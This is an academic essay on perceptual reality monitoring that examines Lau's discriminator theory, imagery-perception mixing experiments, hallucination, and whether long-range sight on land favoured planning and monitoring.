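Michel describes the discriminator's output as a pointer combined with a verdict. In a computer, a pointer is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. Suppose the signal at address 101 represents a red dot. The output would point to address 101 and classify the signal stored there, either as showing what is currently in front of the person or as a product of the person's own brain. This is a higher-order representation, and other systems can follow the pointer if they need to know about the dot. The discriminator therefore doesn't need its own picture of everything a person can see.

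When monitoring classifies the signal as perception, the output produces a strong tendency to believe that the dot is there, even in someone who knows it isn't. This would explain why two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. The pointer is the more speculative part of the proposal, since neurons have no obvious equivalent of a numbered address.

### Two related models

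The discriminator takes its name from generative adversarial networks, a type of machine-learning system in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces artificial examples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The discriminator learns from its mistakes, and the generator learns to produce examples that fool it. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated examples, the best probability it can assign to an example x being real is

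D(x) = p_real(x) / [p_real(x) + p_generated(x)]

where each p is how often that source produces x. If real photographs produce a certain picture four times as often as the generator does, the answer is 0.8. If the generator becomes perfect, the answer is 0.5 for every picture and the discriminator can only guess. By analogy, the more lifelike an animal's imagery becomes, the less its discriminator can learn from the image alone.

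Gershman's *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019) applies this scheme to the brain and argues that telling reality from imagination is important for learning and inference. This suggests a different function from the one Lau proposes. A discriminator might have evolved because it trained the brain to model the world accurately, and only later begun to protect animals from acting on what they imagined.

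The analogy also raises a difficulty, because an artificial discriminator relies on software that records which training examples are real. A brain that kept such a record would already know where its signals came from. Without one, it would have to learn from consequences, such as whether a hand reaching for an apple touches anything. That seems possible for objects within reach, but feedback about distant ones is slow and patchy.

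Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, places the higher-order representation inside a single model of how sensory signals arise. Some states in the model represent particular contents, such as a dog or a fox, and a more abstract state represents whether there is anything to perceive at all. If the evidence gives a 45% chance of a dog, a 45% chance of a fox and a 10% chance of nothing, the observer can't tell which animal it is but should be 90% sure that something is there. The model could also include a state for whether the content comes from outside or from imagination. The observer would then tell the two apart by ordinary inference, without a separate checking mechanism or two competing networks.

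### Mistaking one for the other

Perky's 1910 experiments provided the first well-known evidence that people can confuse perception with imagination. She asked people to describe objects they were imagining while she secretly showed them dim images of the same objects. They reported the real images as imagined. Later studies found that people make this mistake only when the real image is barely visible, and that they recognise stronger images as real.

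Some of these results could instead arise because imagery interferes with vision. Segal and Fusella found that imagery lowers sensitivity to real stimuli, particularly when both involve the same sense. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper, notes that even images nobody would confuse with the stimulus can make it harder to detect. People may therefore sometimes miss a faint picture without mistaking it for something they imagined. Yet Farah and Smith found that imagery can also make a stimulus easier to detect, so interference does not fully explain the results either.

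In a modern version of such experiments, participants might quickly learn that real stimuli sometimes appear, which would change how they respond. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by giving each participant only one trial. They compared two hypotheses. The first is that the brain uses its intention to imagine something to discount the resulting signals. The second is that it mixes imagined and perceived signals and treats the total as real if it is strong enough. The table illustrates the difference with invented signal strengths and a threshold of 1.

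| Situation | Strength from the stimulus | Strength from imagery | Total if the brain mixes them | Total if it discounts imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, no imagery | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Faint pattern, matching imagery | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| No pattern, ordinary imagery | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No pattern, very vivid imagery | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The brain may mix signals from perception and imagination, and treat a pattern as real when the combined signal exceeds a "reality threshold". Imagining a pattern would then help a faint real one cross the threshold, and very vivid imagery could cross it with no pattern there. Neither would happen if the brain discounted imagery completely. The results supported the mixing account.

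Mixing might also explain Perky's result. If a real image is so faint that the total stays below the threshold, it would make the imagined one more vivid. Similarly, in a later brain-scanning study led by Dijkstra, participants described their imagery as more vivid when a real pattern was present, provided it matched what they were imagining, according to Scientific American.

In that study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), participants imagined diagonal lines in the scanner while the researchers sometimes projected real ones. Their judgements of what was real depended on the combined strength of imagined and perceived signals in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Fluctuations in activity there also predicted when they would confuse imagined and real lines. Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* adds that the anterior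 insula, towards the front of the brain, was more active both when they saw the projected lines and when they mistook imagined lines for real ones.

*Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) interprets the result as higher brain regions monitoring signals in the fusiform gyrus. That would fit Lau's theory, but a simpler mechanism could also explain the data. A reality threshold is a criterion in the sense of signal detection theory, and any circuit that responds only to input above a certain strength has one. Such a circuit could stop a person from taking faint mental images for real without representing anything about that person's perception. The activity in the insula might be part of a monitor, or it might result from deciding that the lines were there.

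The case for monitoring would be stronger with evidence that the brain adjusts the threshold to the vividness of its own imagery. If it does, people with unusually vivid imagery should have a higher threshold to compensate. *Beyond the reducing valve* predicts the opposite, that vivid imagers have a lower threshold and more readily accept internally generated images as real. This is a hypothesis for future experiments, but if it is correct, the threshold does not compensate for vivid imagery.

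Confidence doesn't seem to correct these errors. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, asked people how confident they were in a detection task that sometimes led them to mistake imagery for perception, and their ratings did not separate the two. A monitor can therefore help an observer recognise some errors without identifying the source of a signal. An animal might need separate mechanisms for these two tasks, with different evolutionary histories.

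### Hallucination

If strength contributes to judgements of reality, people with more vivid imagery should hallucinate more. Dijkstra and colleagues cite several studies that fit this prediction. People with schizophrenia have more vivid visual imagery on average. Among people with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease, those with more vivid imagery are more likely to have visual hallucinations. Hallucinations also tend to arise without voluntary control, which removes another cue to their origin.

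These findings don't show that the monitor is faulty, because an abnormally strong image will pass a normal threshold, and disease may affect both imagery and judgement. Evidence about the front of the brain bears more directly on the monitor. Michel cites work on the paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the medial prefrontal cortex that varies in size from person to person. Its size correlates with performance on reality monitoring tasks, and its shape helps distinguish patients with schizophrenia who hallucinate from those who do not.

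This suggests that hallucination involves how signals are evaluated as well as how strong they are. But the evidence is correlational, and reality monitoring tasks often test whether people remember if they heard a word or thought of it. Someone could do poorly on such a task and still have no difficulty telling a present sound from an imagined one, so the link between the two abilities needs separate evidence.

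### Why people don't believe vivid images

David Hume held that people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary. *Imagery* reports that Thomas Reid disagreed and thought it nonsensical that sensation, memory, belief and imagination should differ only in degree. Vividness cannot be the only criterion, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects. In the brain-scanning study that compared seeing with imagining, participants gave their images the highest of four vividness ratings on 35% of trials, although they knew they were imagining. People with hyperphantasia, or extremely vivid imagery, also usually recognise their images as imaginary.

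Dijkstra and colleagues propose that reality monitoring operates at more than one level. Sensory evidence can make an experience feel real even when the person knows from other information that it isn't. In a lucid dream, for example, the dreamer sees a convincing scene but knows it is a dream. Someone with hyperphantasia may likewise have strong sensory evidence but discount it because they chose to produce the image.

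Some supporters of Lau's theory go further and suggest that the monitor initially classifies all conscious imagery as a reliable signal about the world, which is why people experience it. Other information then overrides the impression that the imagined thing is real. If so, imagining something should make a person somewhat inclined to believe it is there, perhaps in proportion to the image's vividness. The evidence that imagined signals add to perceived ones gives this some support.

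However, this answer weakens the case that monitoring evolved to separate perception from imagination. If the monitor accepts the images that most resemble perception, then we tell the most important cases apart by knowing that we are imagining. The monitor would only exclude faint signals, which a threshold could do. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Michel's version of the discriminator, which can use voluntary control as a cue and mark a signal as internally generated. If that cue were effective, a deliberate image would not pass as real.

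People with aphantasia, who lack voluntary mental images, do well on many tasks that seem to require imagery, such as comparing remembered shapes. One explanation, which *Aphantasia as a window into unconscious internal processing* explores, is that they form images unconsciously. Supporters of the view just described suggest that aphantasia may even be ideal for reality monitoring, because these people's simulations serve their purpose without ever being mistaken for perception.

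If that is right, conscious imagery may be an unwanted side effect of a monitor that lets some imagined signals through. But aphantasia has other possible explanations. People with the condition may solve the tasks by verbal or spatial reasoning, or the signals sent back to their early visual areas may be too weak to produce an experience. If the signals are too weak, the weak connections would themselves prevent confusion between imagination and perception, and there would be little need for a monitor.

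### One verdict or several

A discriminator that accepts the single most probable interpretation as real and rejects the rest minimises the number of errors. It minimises the harm from those errors only if they all cost the same, which is rarely true for an animal. Treating a signal as real is the better choice when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

where p is the probability that the signal is real and each C is the cost of that error. Suppose an animal has a signal of a predator with p = 0.3. If jumping aside needlessly costs 1 unit and failing to jump from a real predator costs 10, it should jump whenever p exceeds 9%. If abandoning a feeding ground needlessly costs 8 units and staying near a real predator costs 10, it should leave only when p exceeds 44%. The animal should therefore jump aside and then carry on feeding. A monitor that labelled the signal "real" or "not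 real" and passed on nothing else could not support both decisions.

The brain could instead switch between the competing interpretations, as it seems to do when each eye receives a different picture and people see first one and then the other. It could also average them, as it does with sight and touch. Averaging would be less helpful if the alternatives were a dog on the left and a dog on the right, because it would put the dog in the middle. A person's experience might not reveal which option the brain uses, because any of them could produce one coherent, slowly changing scene if the brain strongly expects the world to be stable.

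This objection counts against a discriminator that always picks one winner, but not against the general idea of a monitor. Michel allows the verdict to include how reliably a signal represents the world, so different systems could apply different thresholds to it. The objection also means that stubborn belief in a single reality, which Lau's theory takes to be the usual effect of a favourable verdict, would often be a poor guide to action.

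### Could a brain do without a monitor?

A brain could label its simulations where it generates them, much as it uses a copy of the motor command to help separate head movements from movements in the world. When frontal areas start an image, they could also signal other areas not to treat it as evidence. This would work best for deliberate imagery. It would work less well for spontaneous noise, which no command produces, or for intrusive images if they arise without a clear intention. The mixing of imagery and perception that Dijkstra and Fleming found also suggests that people don't fully discount even deliberate images.

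Alternatively, the brain could prevent simulations from having dangerous effects. People accept most of their dreams as real, yet they seldom act them out, because the brainstem blocks most commands to the muscles during the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams. This keeps the sleeper safe even though the monitoring has failed. A complete block would not suit an awake animal, since imagining is useful only if it influences what the animal does. A monkey that imagines a branch breaking should avoid stepping on it, but should not grab for support as if it were already falling. The brain could achieve this without assessing the signal's source if the simulation were connected to the circuits that compare options but not to the circuits for emergency reactions.

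The brain could also keep simulation apart from perception by using separate times or formats for each. Activity in the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, can alternate between two possible paths ahead, representing one path in each cycle of about an eighth of a second. Circuits that responded only at certain points in such a rhythm could ignore simulations that arrived at other points.

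There is some evidence that perception and imagery differ in format. *Decoding individual natural scene representations during perception and imagery* trained a computer program to tell from brain scans of 28 people whether they were seeing or imagining a scene. Given a random trial of each kind, the probability that the program ranked the perception trial as more like perception ranged from 0.73 in the retrosplenial cortex to 0.88 in the occipital place area (d′ of about 0.9 and 1.7), where guessing would give 0.5. Activity in these regions therefore contains information about whether a scene is seen or imagined. But the program learned from trials labeled as perception or imagery, and it may have relied on differences that the brain itself doesn't use.

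Each of these arrangements leaves some risk of confusing imagination with perception, which a monitor could reduce. Completely separate tissue for imagining would remove most of the risk, but it would require extra resources and lack the detailed knowledge of objects already stored in the visual areas. The best version of the evolutionary argument is that reusing those areas saves resources but creates a risk of confusion, which makes a monitor useful.

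Keeping imagery faint might be enough to prevent confusion, which weakens the argument that monitoring is for telling perception from imagination. If imagined signals are on average three standard deviations below the reality threshold, only about one in 740 will cross it. An occasional needless jump would do an animal very little harm, and the natural weakness of feedback connections would keep imagery faint without any further adaptation. A monitor becomes worthwhile when strong, detailed simulations bring a large benefit, for instance in planning an escape, because keeping them faint would sacrifice that benefit.

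It is also uncertain how widespread the ability is. In *Peeking ahead in space and time*, Suddendorf and Redshaw argue that reality monitoring develops relatively late in children and that not all land animals share it. They may mean a more demanding ability than Lau does. A toddler who cannot say whether she saw a biscuit or imagined it still reaches for the biscuits in front of her and believes they are there. If Lau's discriminator produces such beliefs, it must work long before children can explain where their ideas come from. We would then learn little about when the discriminator evolved from tests of how well people remember the source of a word.

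## Did seeing farther on land create the need for monitoring?

One proposal is that animals with a lot to gain from detailed simulation, and so from a monitor, became common after vertebrates moved onto land, roughly 400 million years ago, because they could see much farther through air than through water. This is the sensory-horizons argument. An animal's sensory horizon is the distance over which it can detect new information without moving. The argument has four premises:

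1. Seeing farther gives an animal more time before it has to respond.
2. With more time, it pays to plan by simulating the results of different actions.
3. Planning of this kind requires the brain to represent things that are not happening, partly with the circuits it uses to perceive.
4. The animal will act on its own simulations unless it keeps them apart from perception.

Proponents conclude that long sight led natural selection to favour a monitor. They add that the monitor could decide when to stop gathering evidence, and that conscious vision emerged with it. The four premises could be true even if conscious vision had some other origin. For instance, de Jong, in *Conscious vision*, accepts that the move to land put evolutionary pressure on the timing of conscious vision but rejects the evidence that conscious vision is slow. His commentary was one of 34 published with the argument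 in June 2026. Several of the other commentators doubt that land mattered so much.

### Sight in water and in air

Water absorbs and scatters light. Its clarity can be expressed as a beam attenuation length, L, the distance over which a parallel beam loses 63% of its light. After a distance d, the fraction left is

fraction remaining = e^(−d/L)

For bluish light, L is up to 24 m in clear ocean and 2–7 m in coastal or fresh water. In air it is over 25,000 m. After 20 m, about 43% of the beam remains in the clearest ocean, 2% in coastal water with an L of 5 m, and 99.9% in air.

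The usual estimate is that visual range grew a hundredfold. This is less than these figures suggest, because a distant animal looks small and may be behind a hill or a tree. If range grows a hundredfold in every direction, the volume an animal can watch grows a millionfold.

In 2017 MacIver and colleagues measured the eye sockets of fossil species from before and after vertebrates moved onto land, and found that eyes nearly tripled in size just before the move. In their models of vision, larger eyes helped very little under water but a great deal in air. They inferred that the animals were looking out over the surface while still living in the water, much as crocodiles do. Large eyes take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, so these animals probably benefited from seeing farther. We cannot tell from eye sockets whether seeing farther helped them plan or just let them start fleeing or chasing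 sooner.

### How much time distance buys

The time an animal has before a predator reaches it is the detection distance divided by the closing speed. The table gives illustrative values. The last column subtracts 0.45 seconds, the longest delay that the argument's proponents attribute to conscious vision.

| Situation | Distance at detection | Closing speed | Time to contact | Time left after 0.45 s |
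|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murky water | 0.5 m | 2 m/s | 0.25 s | None |
| Clearer water | 5 m | 2 m/s | 2.5 s | 2.05 s |
| Open land | 100 m | 15 m/s | 6.7 s | 6.2 s |

In rodents and humans, the brain can run through a sequence of possible future positions in under 0.2 seconds. The animal in clearer water therefore has time for about ten such sequences and the one on land for about thirty, though both need most of that time to escape.

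In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) estimate that an animal on land has at least 100 times as long to decide as one in water. That would follow if predators were equally fast in both places. In the table, the predator on land is faster, so the animal on land has only 27 times as long as the one in murky water, even though it detects the predator at 200 times the distance. The animals in the first two rows are also both in water, yet the first has no time to plan and the second has some.

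Allen makes a similar objection in *Fish see further than you might think*. He argues that the objects that matter to fish are far enough away to fall outside the 450-millisecond window, and that reality monitoring, if it is an important function of consciousness, probably evolved well before vertebrates reached land. The proponents hold that a fish can usually detect objects such as predators only one or two body lengths away. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, a fish has to detect a predator more than 0.9 m away to have any time left after the delay. By the proponents' rule, a fish 10 cm long would get at most 0.1 seconds' warning, but one a metre long could get up to one second. They may therefore be right about small fish and Allen about large ones, in which case the first premise doesn't single out the move to land.

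### Habit and planning

Animals can choose actions without thinking about consequences. In model-free control, an animal acts by reflex or learned habit. A habit depends on a stored value for each action, which the animal adjusts after seeing how the action turns out:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the stored value of pressing is 1, and α is 0.1. If the food then becomes worthless to the rat, perhaps because it now tastes disgusting, the stored value is still 1 and the rat presses as readily as before. Each press then lowers the value by a tenth of its current level, so it takes seven presses to fall below a half. Experimenters have found this kind of persistence in rats whose lever-pressing has become habitual.

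In model-based planning, an animal uses an internal model of the world to work out what each action would lead to. It can calculate the value of an action from what it now knows:

value of action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × current value of outcome

If a rat knows that pressing a lever produces food it no longer wants, it can work out that pressing has no value without pressing the lever. It can also find a new route when its usual one is blocked.

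Planning is slow because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with each added move. An animal that can move in four directions has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves and about 268 million sequences of fourteen. Looking up a habit takes the same time however long the sequence. According to this argument, planning is therefore useful when an animal can see far enough to have time for it. When a predator is half a metre away, an animal that stops to compare routes will probably be caught, so a reflex is better.

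### A simulated chase

The second premise requires more than spare time, because an animal with a long warning could still rely on a good habit. Mugan and MacIver used computer simulations to find out when planning would help. A prey animal had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 cells to reach a refuge on the far side, at least fourteen moves away. The predator started in a random place and moved on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey directly 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise. A run ended when the prey reached the refuge or was caught, or after 200 steps.

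The researchers compared two ways of controlling the prey. Planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior. Before every move, they simulated their own possible moves and the predator's responses, building a tree of possible futures, a method that game-playing programs also use. The researchers varied the number of simulated states from 1 to 5,000, and 5,000 was enough to look about six moves ahead. When the predator was out of sight, the prey assigned a probability to each place it might be. If they gave one cell a 90% chance, about nine in ten of their simulations began with the predator there.

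Habit-driven prey chose from routes that had previously brought planning prey to safety. They favored those that had worked well before and followed the chosen route to the end, whatever the predator did.

One set of simulations represented open water, with no obstacles and prey that could see between one and five cells ahead. For each combination of visual range and amount of planning, the researchers ran 100 trials from each of 20 predator starting positions. Prey that saw farther survived more often and benefited more from additional planning. But at every visual range, prey that followed habits survived about as often as the best planners, with no statistically significant difference. The successful routes were simple and mostly kept to the edges of the grid, so prey gained little by working out a new one.

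In the simulations of land, the prey could see across the whole grid except where obstacles blocked the view. The researchers tested 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. They measured clutter as entropy, which I have no need of here beyond its equivalent in blocked cells:

| Cells blocked (approximate) | Survival of the best planners compared with habit |
|---|---|
| 0–5% | No significant difference |
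| 8–15% | Planners survived significantly more often |
| 19–32% | No significant difference |

Planning prey also survived most often at the middle level of clutter, where the predator kept disappearing and reappearing and the best route depended on its movements. Some prey escaped by dodging back and forth behind an obstacle. Prey had nowhere to hide when obstacles were few, and few routes to choose from when there were many. In the layouts that had produced the most varied escapes, planners that could see no more than five cells did no better than habit-driven prey with long sight.

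Mugan and MacIver compared the pattern of gaps between obstacles in their grids with published measurements of real habitats. Planning had a clear advantage in grids that resembled savanna, where open ground separates patches of cover, but no significant advantage in grids that resembled open seabed, coral reefs or salt marshes.

These results support a narrower version of the second premise, in which planning helps when an animal can see far and its surroundings are moderately cluttered. They don't test the role of time, because the prey could simulate 5,000 states before each move while the predator waited. The comparison also favoured planning, since real animals that act by reflex or habit can still respond to where a predator is now. A habit that linked each new predator position to a good move might have removed much of planning's advantage.

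In their supplement, Mugan and MacIver also acknowledge that the grid allowed at most a fifteenfold increase in visual range, well short of a hundredfold. They consider their planning method biologically unrealistic, but expect it to give an upper limit on how well real animals could do with methods that need less computation, such as planning a few subgoals and reaching each by habit.

### Planning under water

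Escaping from predators is only a small part of what animals do. Browning and Veit, in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, agree that conscious vision is too slow for sudden escapes, but point out that aquatic animals also move between feeding grounds, look for shelter and deal with others of their species. Many sharks stalk or ambush their prey, and cleaner fish inspect other fish for parasites. A patch of coral stays still, so a fish looking at it has time to decide what to do, limited only by its hunger and the threat from its enemies.

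An animal has to find its way around before it has any habits to follow. A proponent could still reply that habits are enough for most slow decisions, because shelters and feeding grounds tend to stay where they are. But Mugan and MacIver themselves think that planning probably first evolved in less changeable situations than a chase, and suggest that early mammals used it to navigate by smell. On that view, long sight extended an existing ability. If planning requires a monitor, the monitor should also have existed before long sight.

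Browning and Veit also object to the focus on vision. Fish can hear, smell, sense electric fields and detect movements in the water with the lateral line, a row of sensors along the body. The lateral line works only at close range, but sound carries a long way under water. Cheng and Tseng, in *Multisensory horizon*, add that hearing covers every direction and reaches places hidden from view. Mugan and MacIver answer that vision and echolocation are special because they quickly reveal the layout of obstacles in fine detail. A distant sound can warn a fish that a predator is coming without showing it where to hide. This is a good reason to think vision helps an animal plan an escape route, though it could still plan with a remembered layout and use sound to update the predator's position.

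There is some evidence that fish use such layouts. Newport and Burt de Perera, in *The visual challenges of short-range navigation in teleost fish*, include spatial mapping among the strategies that bony fish may use to find their way. Tide-pool gobies can jump between pools after learning the layout of the area. Groupers recruit moray eels to hunt with them and indicate where prey is hiding in the reef. But having a map does not show that a fish plans, because animals can use maps for other purposes, as Mugan and MacIver note. A grouper could also learn by trial and error that a particular signal brings an eel. The gobies are harder to dismiss, because a fish that jumps towards a pool it cannot see must be relying on memory.

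In *Conscious vision in fish*, Jablonka and Englander draw on what is known about fish cognition and evolution to argue that most fish probably see consciously, and that this ability evolved well before vertebrates lived on land. Even if they are right, fish might not monitor their perception, because according to many theories, consciousness doesn't require monitoring.

### Cases that don't fit the move to land

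The argument's proponents allow for several exceptions. They suggest that coral reefs and tide pools, which are cluttered like many habitats on land, may favour planning. Octopuses deceive predators and rivals over moderate distances. Archerfish shoot jets of water at insects above the surface, so they benefit from the clarity of air without leaving the water. Whales and dolphins descend from land mammals, and many use echolocation, which reaches much farther under water than sight.

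Most of these exceptions are reasonable, but together they change the claim. It is now about whether an animal can detect things early enough, in surroundings varied enough, for planning to help. Moving onto land was one way to meet those conditions. The exception for reefs fits poorly with Mugan and MacIver's results, in which grids resembling reefs were too cluttered to give planning an advantage. Unless proponents say in advance how much range and clutter an animal needs for planning to help, they could explain any fish that turned out to plan by calling its habitat unusual.

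Jumping spiders support part of the argument. They hunt by sight from a distance, and experiments indicate that they can act in one place on information they gathered in another. According to Mugan and MacIver, jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, show the best evidence of planning among invertebrates, and both see far more sharply than most of their relatives. The two groups evolved sharp vision separately from each other and from vertebrates, which suggests that sharp sight and planning tend to evolve together. Cephalopods, however, evolved both without moving onto land.

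The spiders make it harder to assess the last premise, that planning requires a monitor. If it always does, then the spiders must have one despite their tiny brains, which is possible because a monitor might be very simple. But spiders may plan without a monitor, in which case the final step of the argument fails. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need evidence not just that the spiders plan, but that they assess their own perception, for example from tests that let them decline a difficult choice.

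Reptiles are also a problem for this idea, because they have lived on land with long sight for as long as the ancestors of mammals and birds have, yet there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver offer several possible explanations in their supplement, including that researchers have not looked hard enough and that reptiles are too close to the ground to see over grass and shrubs. They favour the explanation that planning takes too much computation for most reptiles. Warm-blooded animals weighing more than a kilogram have brains 10 to 40 times larger for their size than cold-blooded ones, and warmth makes neurons work faster.

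If this is right, long sight was not enough to produce planning. Mammals and birds would probably have evolved planning separately, more than 100 million years after their common ancestors moved onto land. The move would have created an opportunity to plan that only some lineages had the brains to use.

### Does planning require a monitor?

Even if long sight favoured planning, it may not have favoured monitoring. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey planned up to 5,000 states before each move and had no monitor. They never mistook an imagined predator for a real one, because the program stored imagined positions separately from observed ones. When the prey could not see the predator, they represented its position as uncertain, but they never assessed how well they were seeing.

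In a further simulation, prey followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and switched to planning as they entered well-connected ones, where they had more ways to go. In the layouts where planning mattered most, they survived about as often as prey that always planned. The switch depended on the shape of the surroundings, so an animal could use it to decide when to plan without representing anything about its own perception.

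A brain that uses its visual circuits to run simulations cannot separate imagined positions from observed ones as easily as a computer program can, so more planning will produce more mistakes. Even if only one imagined signal in 740 crosses the reality threshold, an animal that runs five simulations a second, each including an imagined predator, will have a false alarm about every two and a half minutes of planning. A single false alarm could be fatal if it made an animal bolt while hiding from a predator.

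This is the best reason to think that planning creates a need for monitoring, but the animal could solve the problem in other ways. If its imagined signals averaged four standard deviations below the threshold instead of three, it would have a false alarm only about once every 1.75 hours of planning. Slightly fainter simulations might therefore be enough, if they were still useful. Separate circuits for emergency escapes might also work. Selection would favour a monitor only if it worked better than these alternatives or used fewer resources.

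MacIver and Dombeck, in *No consciousness without continents*, are more favourable. They regard the argument as a testable account of how consciousness benefited animals, and accept that life on land offered so many possible futures that animals had to separate the real from the hypothetical to survive. MacIver also worked on the fossil study and the simulations, so their support is not independent. But they object that the argument leaves conscious planning unexplained. Its proponents hold that the brain's simulations are largely unconscious because each is completed so quickly, yet people also plan by deliberately picturing what they might do. Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, object more generally that both planning and reality monitoring can be implemented without consciousness.

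The step from planning to monitoring is the weakest in the argument. The evidence that air lengthened sight is very strong, and the simulations give some support to the claim that long sight made planning more useful in certain habitats. But nobody has shown that animals that plan need a monitor to tell their simulations from perception. Researchers could begin to test this by modifying the chase so that prey sometimes mistake imagined predators for real ones. They could then compare prey that had a monitor that also put them at some disadvantage with prey that relied on fainter simulations or separate escape circuits. If prey with monitors survived more often, and did so mainly where long sight made planning worthwhile, the result would support the argument's conclusion as well as its premises.

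## Is monitoring what conscious vision is for?

Proponents of the sensory-horizons argument hold that monitoring evolved because it helped animals plan. They also accept Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, on which a percept is conscious because it is monitored. The two claims are independent. Monitoring could have evolved for planning in animals that had no conscious experience, and it could be what makes percepts conscious even if it evolved for another reason.

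Together, the claims imply that conscious vision has a function. If a conscious percept is one that the discriminator has marked as reflecting the world now, then any benefit the mark gives an animal is a benefit of consciousness. This depends on consciousness and monitoring being the same thing. If consciousness only accompanies monitoring, as a thumping sound accompanies a heartbeat without moving any blood, then consciousness could be useless even if monitoring is very useful.

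Defenders of the identity argue that it explains some puzzling features of experience. King and Wyart (2021) presented images in a rapid stream and could still decode them from brain activity up to a second later. The brain must have held several images at once, yet people seem to experience one at a time. This would make sense if the discriminator marked only one of them as current. The identity would also explain why seeing something inclines us to believe it is there, and why patients with blindsight never insist that the things they detect on their blind side are there.

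Rival theories can explain much of this too. According to global workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, and the systems that form beliefs would be among them. Proponents of the monitoring view say that their account of what consciousness does is compatible with such theories. So evidence that conscious vision helps with planning would not show that monitoring makes vision conscious.

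### Rosenthal's doubts

A higher-order theorist need not think that consciousness has much of a function. In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) accepts that animals benefit from being awake and from being conscious of the things around them, but he doubts that they also benefit from having mental states that are themselves conscious. On his theory, a state is conscious when the subject has a suitable thought about being in it. For example, a thirsty person who thinks that they want water has a conscious thirst, but the thirst would lead them to walk to the tap even without that thought.

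*Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* quotes his alternative explanation that the consciousness of mental states is probably a by-product of psychological processes already in place. He connects some of those processes with language. The paper contrasts his view with Lau's view that the function of consciousness is reality monitoring.

Lau and Rosenthal disagree about whether a higher-order representation changes what the first-order one can do. In Lau's theory it does, because a signal has to pass the discriminator before it can produce a belief about the world. In Rosenthal's theory, the first-order state has most of its effects without it. However, his paper concentrates on thoughts and desires, and perception may be different because a visual signal can come from imagination or noise, while people don't need to check whether their thirst came from outside.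 Rosenthal could also accept that the brain contains a useful discriminator but deny that it makes anything conscious.

### How a later event can change what people see

The proponents' main evidence about function comes from timing. If a person becomes aware of an object only after a delay, that awareness cannot guide anything they do before then.

One way to estimate the delay is to show a shape briefly and then, about 70 milliseconds later, a second figure that closely surrounds it. People who would otherwise have seen the shape report seeing nothing there. The second figure could not have prevented awareness that had already occurred, so awareness apparently takes more than 70 milliseconds. Psychologists call an effect like this postdiction, because an event after the stimulus changes how people report the stimulus looked.

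Each effect gives only a minimum for how long awareness takes to form. A surrounding figure that appears after 130 ms no longer hides the shape, but awareness may not have formed by then, because something else might still change the percept. Researchers have therefore looked for effects with longer delays.

| First stimulus | Later event | Delay at which it still works | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
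| Brief shape | Surrounding figure | 70 ms | The shape disappears |
| Two aligned segments of a slanted line | Rectangle in the gap between them | 200 ms | The segments look misaligned (the Poggendorff illusion) |
| Two lines with opposite offsets, in quick succession | Magnetic pulse to early visual cortex | About 320–350 ms | A different offset dominates |
| Striped patch | Cue that draws attention to where it was | 400 ms after it has gone | The patch seems more visible and is easier to judge |
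| First line of a moving stream | Line with the opposite offset | 450 ms | People can no longer tell which way the first line was offset |

The offsets belong to a vernier, a figure made of two vertical bars, one above the other, with one shifted slightly to the left or right. In the moving stream described in *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, a central vernier appears first, followed by pairs of lines on either side, and people see two streams spreading outwards. The later lines hide the central vernier, but its offset seems to travel with them, so they look offset although they are straight.

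In the experiments in *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019), people could identify the direction of the first line's offset about 75% of the time. When a line up to 450 ms later had the opposite offset, the two cancelled and accuracy fell to chance. Explaining the experiment to people and telling them to concentrate on the first line didn't help.

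Whether offsets merge depends on more than how close together they are in time. People asked to report the second offset separately could not do so when it came at 330 ms, but when it came at 490 ms, about 73% of their answers matched it. With three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 ms, the first two merged even though they were 330 ms apart, while people could still report the third separately, only 160 ms after the second. This suggests that the brain collects information for a limited period after the stream begins, settles on an interpretation, and then starts again. *Information Integration and Information Storage in Retinotopic and Non-Retinotopic Sensory Memory* reports that the length of this period depends on the observer.

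The magnetic pulse gives a similar figure, although nothing new appears on the screen at the longer delay. *Invisibility and interpretation* concludes from this work that consciousness does not emerge before 420 ms. It suggests that the delay is so long because people and the objects around them are constantly moving, so the brain has to combine information over time. This explanation does not involve planning and would apply equally to fish and monkeys.

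The proponents suggest instead that a monitor keeps the period open until the signal seems reliable enough, and they predict longer periods when signals are poor. This conflicts with the paper on processing load, whose title attributes the duration to load rather than to the evidence in the stimulus. The two may be compatible if a heavy load itself makes signals less reliable, but the result does not directly support a monitor that waits for better evidence.

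### Acting before seeing

People can act on what they see well before 350 ms have passed. When two pictures appear and only one contains an animal, their eyes can start moving towards that picture in under 150 ms. A baseball thrown at 100 miles per hour reaches the batter in about 375 ms. If the batter becomes aware of the throw only after 350 ms, the ball has already covered 93% of the distance, and unconscious vision must have guided most of the swing.

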